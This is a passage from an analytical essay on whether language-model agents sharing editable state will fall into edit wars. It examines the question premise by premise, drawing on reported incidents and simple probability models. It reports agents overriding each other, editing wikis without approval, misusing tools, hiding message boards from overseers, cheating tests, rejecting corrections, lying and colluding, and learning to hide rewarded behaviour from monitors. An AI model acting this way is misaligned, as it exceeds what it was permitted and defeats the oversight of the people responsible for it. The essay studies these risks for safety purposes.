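| Conditional write | Overwriting unseen changes | Reading again and overwriting, making trivial changes to block others | Repeated work after a rejection |
| Charge per write | Persisting | Outspending the rival, disguising reverts | Every useful write costs more |
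| Random draw | Racing | Entering more than once, asking for a new draw | Waiting for the draw |
| Referral | Persisting, if the field is locked | Starting or prolonging disputes to keep the interim value | Somebody has to be available to decide |

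## Will groups of language-model agents fall into edit wars? The argument, premise by premise

In the migration experiment, every model ended up fighting over the server, but Anthropic had set the task so that at most one agent could succeed. The case for expecting edit wars outside such experiments has five premises:

1. Language-model agents will share state governed by timing rules.
2. Some of them will have instructions that no single version can satisfy.
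3. They will do what the rule rewards.
4. Nobody will stop them in time.
5. The harm will go beyond wasted work.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to produce edit wars, and premises 4 and 5 make them serious. All five have to hold for the same system. The argument fails if the only agents with conflicting instructions work on systems that somebody watches closely.

### Agents will share state governed by timing rules

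Paliskara and colleagues list several recent products that already allow this sharing. A tool from the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add food to one group cart. Slack Code brings agents from different companies into a team's chat channels, and OpenAI's dots give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

Not every shared item has a timing rule, though. Two agents that each add a dish to a cart don't overwrite each other, and neither do two that post messages in a channel. Agents can only fight over something that has one value at a time, such as the delivery address or whether the order has been placed. Once one agent places the order, the others presumably can't change it, which makes this a first-arrival rule. Paliskara and colleagues found that blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed group orders than rerunning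 the task did, so some agents had probably been ordering too early.

Wikipedia applies last-writer-wins to every article, and language-model agents have started to edit it. An agent called TomWikiAssist began writing articles in the first week of March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it ran on Claude. One editor stopped it with a string of characters that triggers Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been ignoring warnings.

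Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules the same month. The old guideline banned only new articles that a language model had written from scratch. The new one also bans model-written text in existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, warned that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

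A ban like this is a good reason to doubt the premise, since agents can't fight over pages they aren't allowed to edit. But it works only if somebody recognises the agent. TomWikiAssist edited at roughly a human pace, and The Wikipedian points out that the existing rules weren't designed to catch agents that do this.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents had edited its wikis without approval, and that it believed OpenAI had operated them. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that in some of the edits the agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation stated that none of the edits were on pages that general readers see (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026).

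These cases show that agents will appear on shared pages even where the rules forbid it, but not that they get into edit wars with each other. The known disputes on Wikipedia so far have been between a language-model agent and human editors.

### Some agents will have incompatible instructions

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents can get incompatible instructions because their principals disagree, as Mathbot's developer did with other editors, or because their principals don't know about each other, as in the migration experiment.

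Agents with the same principal could also end up with conflicting goals because of faulty memory. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which 27 agents work together on open-ended goals. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how each agent condenses its memory file when the file gets too long. The condensed file keeps the agent's conclusions but often loses the doubts and reasons behind them. An agent whose notes record only that the timeout should be A might keep restoring A after its user had changed their mind and told a different agent.

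One objection is that most large teams of agents have one owner and one goal. Martin's thousand agents all worked toward the same proof. Real conflict was also very rare among Wikipedia's bots, even though they had many owners.

Rare conflicts become likely in a large enough group, however. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If there are *m* pairs, and each has a probability *p* of having incompatible instructions for something they share, the probability of at least one conflict is:

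1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

Suppose *p* is one in a thousand. With 10 agents there are 45 pairs and a 4.4% chance of at least one conflict. With 30 agents the chance is 35%, and with 100 it is 99.3%. Splitting the 100 agents into ten equal groups that share nothing with each other cuts the number of pairs that can conflict from 4,950 to 450, and the chance of a conflict to 36%.

The formula assumes that conflicts between pairs are independent. This assumption is wrong for a team whose instructions all come from one careful person, but more reasonable for a public page or a marketplace, where nobody checks the instructions against each other. The premise is therefore much safer to assume there than for a company's own agents.

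### They will do what the rule rewards

Under a last-writer-wins rule, an agent does better if it keeps overwriting other agents' edits. It could come to do this because its designer built it to, because it works out during a task that overwriting helps, or because its training rewarded it.

**The designer builds in persistence.** OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. An owner who adds "make sure the timeout is A" has built an agent that will keep restoring A, probably without expecting another agent to keep changing it. If another agent checks once a minute and changes it back, the timeout would be A for about 30 seconds in every half hour, or 1.7% of the time. If the owner notices, the easy fix is to make the agent check more often.

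Owners may also learn from one another. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) imagines 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a catch. Bariach asks how many will turn back next time. This thought experiment doesn't establish how owners behave, but people whose polite agents keep losing would face much the same choice.

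**The agent reasons its way there.** In the migration experiment, agents noticed that their work kept disappearing and looked for ways to protect it. TomWikiAssist is a less clear example, because at least some of its persistence came from its operator. After the block, it complained on its own talk page about an editor's conduct, and when editors closed that page to it as well, it published a blog post about the affair. Gizmodo reports that the operator admitted he "might have suggested" writing about the experience. The Wikipedian also describes evidence that he changed the agent's code between the first use of the stop string, which worked, and the second, which didn't.

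*Agents of Chaos* is better evidence against this route. Its agents rarely did anything unprompted and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Two of them ran on Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models that fought longest over the backend. The tasks may explain the difference, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had open-ended jobs and an owner to ask, while the migration agents had a precise target and no obvious person to ask.

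An agent can also persist without any reasoning about rewards, because it doesn't know when to stop. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* kept answering emails it had already answered, because its instructions gave no condition for finishing. An Opus 4.6 agent in the AI Village wrote, "The hardest skill for an agent is stopping." Other agents there stopped too early, and a group of agents like that wouldn't keep an edit war going for long. One quit 80 minutes early after promising to make progress.

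**Training rewards it.** Anderson describes three ways in which companies might train agents in groups, each with its own hazard:

- In fully cooperative training, agents learn to work under another agent that hands out tasks. They may become too willing to go along with a group. OpenAI believes that such training helped to make its agents defer to each other when they attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026.
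- In relative-performance training, an agent's reward depends on how much it seems to have contributed. It gains by claiming credit and by hiding its work so that others can't take it.
- In competitive training, such as a simulated business contest, agents may learn to exploit their rivals or seek power over them.

Relative-performance training could reward overwriting by accident. Suppose two agents write equally good versions of a 100-line function, and the grader gives each agent credit for its own lines in the finished file. The agent that saves last gets credit for all 100 lines, and the other gets none. Over many rounds, training would favour agents that wait and then overwrite the other agent's work. If, as Anderson expects, agents learn to hide any behaviour that still earns a reward, adding a second model to watch for overwriting wouldn't reliably help.

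This route is still mostly a forecast. The only publicly known group training is cooperative, although Anderson expects more varied kinds as companies prepare agents for larger tasks. The best evidence that training matters comes from the simulated vending business, where Claude stopped lying and forming cartels once Anthropic removed some of the training.

Wikipedia's bots raise a more basic problem for the premise. They followed fixed programs and gained nothing by winning, yet some reverted each other for years. If edit wars can happen without incentives, it isn't obvious why incentives matter.

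The objection is correct that two programs with opposite instructions are enough to start an edit war, so the argument would not need premise 3 if it only had to predict that some edit wars will occur. But incentives affect how an edit war develops. Mathbot never sped up or tried to disable FrescoBot, while the migration agents were disabling each other's accounts within four hours. Incentives also matter for the remedy, because a new settlement rule can change how an adaptive agent behaves, but a bot with fixed rules will carry on until somebody rewrites it.

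### Nobody will stop them in time

The number of writes in an edit war is roughly the time it takes people to stop it, divided by the average time between writes.

| Time between writes | Stopped after an hour | Stopped after a day | Stopped after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| One minute | 60 | 1,440 | 86,400 |
| One second | 3,600 | 86,400 | 5.2 million |

Cost might stop the agents first. Public accounts of recent incidents don't include a cost per write, but suppose that reading a file and changing it costs an agent's owner five cents. At one write a minute, the edit war costs $72 a day, or $36 for each of two owners. A company could easily miss that for a few days, though after 60 days each owner would have spent $2,160. If the agents write small scripts to make the changes, as they did in the migration experiment, each write costs almost nothing, so the owners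 wouldn't notice the edit war from their bills.

Recent cases suggest that people can take from days to months to notice what agents are doing. Wikipedia's volunteers caught TomWikiAssist within days. OpenAI's agents were much harder to stop on DseWiki, a German programming site where they found a flaw and set up a message board to discuss cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits in about two months (Business Today, 2026), roughly one every six minutes. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

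Undoing the agents' work isn't enough to stop them if nobody realises what the work is. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had also set up a hidden message board in one of the company's internal systems. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the board without knowing it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again.

Telling agents to stop may not work either. In the AI Village, agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. In a game there, the agents voted out a colleague because of a technical fault, then let the vote stand after an administrator explained what had happened. Kozobarich says that agents usually accept corrections, but removing an agent's access is safer than arguing with it.

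The strongest objection to this premise is that the agents may stop by themselves. Newer models mostly settled the dispute over the backend within two hours, before many companies would have noticed it. The fastest edit wars are also the easiest to detect automatically, because few files in normal use change every second for an hour. A company that monitors its own systems could therefore stop most edit wars early. The premise is more convincing for a site like DseWiki, where different organisations owned the agents and the site.

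### The harm will go beyond wasted work

An edit war over one field can destroy the work of agents that aren't involved in the dispute. Suppose the A-agent and the B-agent each save an old copy of the whole file whenever they reset the timeout. On the original schedule, one of them writes at least every 40 seconds, so any line that a third agent adds will disappear within 40 seconds.

Heavy traffic can also do damage. Greig reports that OpenAI's agents sent Wikimedia's sites millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. Most of the requests were to read pages, and the Foundation is unsure how much they contributed to the outage. An edit war can also produce heavy traffic if both sides keep checking for changes.

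Sabotage needs more than permission to edit. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent with broad permissions that took a drastic step over something minor. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. The researcher agreed, and the agent lost access to its mail. No one was in conflict, and the researcher had pushed for the deletion, but the agent caused its owner a much bigger problem than the one it was trying to solve.

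However, most known edit wars between bots did little damage, and readers couldn't see the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. The Wikimedia Foundation found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised its systems or data. The worst behaviour in the migration experiment depended on administrator rights that the researchers had chosen to give the agents. Bots can rewrite links for two years without doing harm, while agents that can delete accounts may do harm within an hour, so the harm from an edit war probably depends more on the agents' permissions than on how long it lasts.

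The last kind of harm occurs when two agents end an edit war by agreeing on something neither user asked for, as some of the migration agents did when they held a tournament. Better monitoring for edit wars wouldn't catch this, because the writes have stopped by then.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Besides miscoordination and conflict, Hammond and colleagues' classification includes collusion.

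| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two coding agents on one project erase each other's functions |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | The A-agent and the B-agent keep resetting the timeout |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when they shouldn't | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

An edit war is a conflict, but some look like coordination problems when judged by the developers' goals rather than the programs'. For example, AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II were in conflict even though their developers wanted the same result.

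A single dispute can also move from one type to another. The migration agents began in conflict, but to the two users whose agents lost, their tournament was close to collusion. A truce in which the agents stop, explain what happened and ask for a person to step in is not collusion. Counting truces without looking at their terms therefore makes a group of agents seem safer than it is.

Training agents to avoid one type of failure may make another more likely. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may cling to their goals, which makes conflict worse, and that agents trained to defer to a group may collude more easily.

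### Does it matter if the agents are copies?

Copies of one model often make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of the 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop", so there was a 35% chance that two agents picked at random had both chosen that name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

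Acting alike is a disadvantage when the agents need to do different things. Suppose the A-agent and the B-agent decide at the same moment whether to give way. The dispute ends cleanly only if exactly one of them does. If each gives way with probability *q*, independently of the other, the chance of that is:

2*q*(1 − *q*)

This is never more than 50%. If the agents are copies that always make the same choice, it is zero, because either both keep fighting or both give up.

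Acting alike helps when the agents need to choose the same thing, such as a tie-breaker. Two copies that can exchange messages may both think it reasonable to let the agent that started first keep the field. The tie-breaker must use a difference that both can see. Communication doesn't guarantee a good result, since copies in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma could talk and still betrayed each other at the same moment.

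The migration experiment suggests that similarity between agents doesn't consistently lead to either conflict or agreement. Every run used three copies of one model, yet Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 mostly didn't. Similarity probably strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, because no copy is different enough to start a fight in a peaceful group or calm a suspicious one.

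Similar agents are also more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose a company has ten shared servers, and a software update has a 10% chance of starting an edit war between the agents on each one. If the servers are independent, the company should expect one edit war, and the chance of ten is one in ten billion. If the agents are all copies that react to the update in the same way, the expected number is still one, but there is a 10% chance of ten edit wars at once. For this reason, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The same advice would apply to an agent that judges disputes.

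Copies can become less alike as they work. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws, the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name had all started at once, before any could see what the others had done. Starting them a few minutes apart might have prevented many of those collisions, but for the A-agent and the B-agent, it would only determine which one wrote first.
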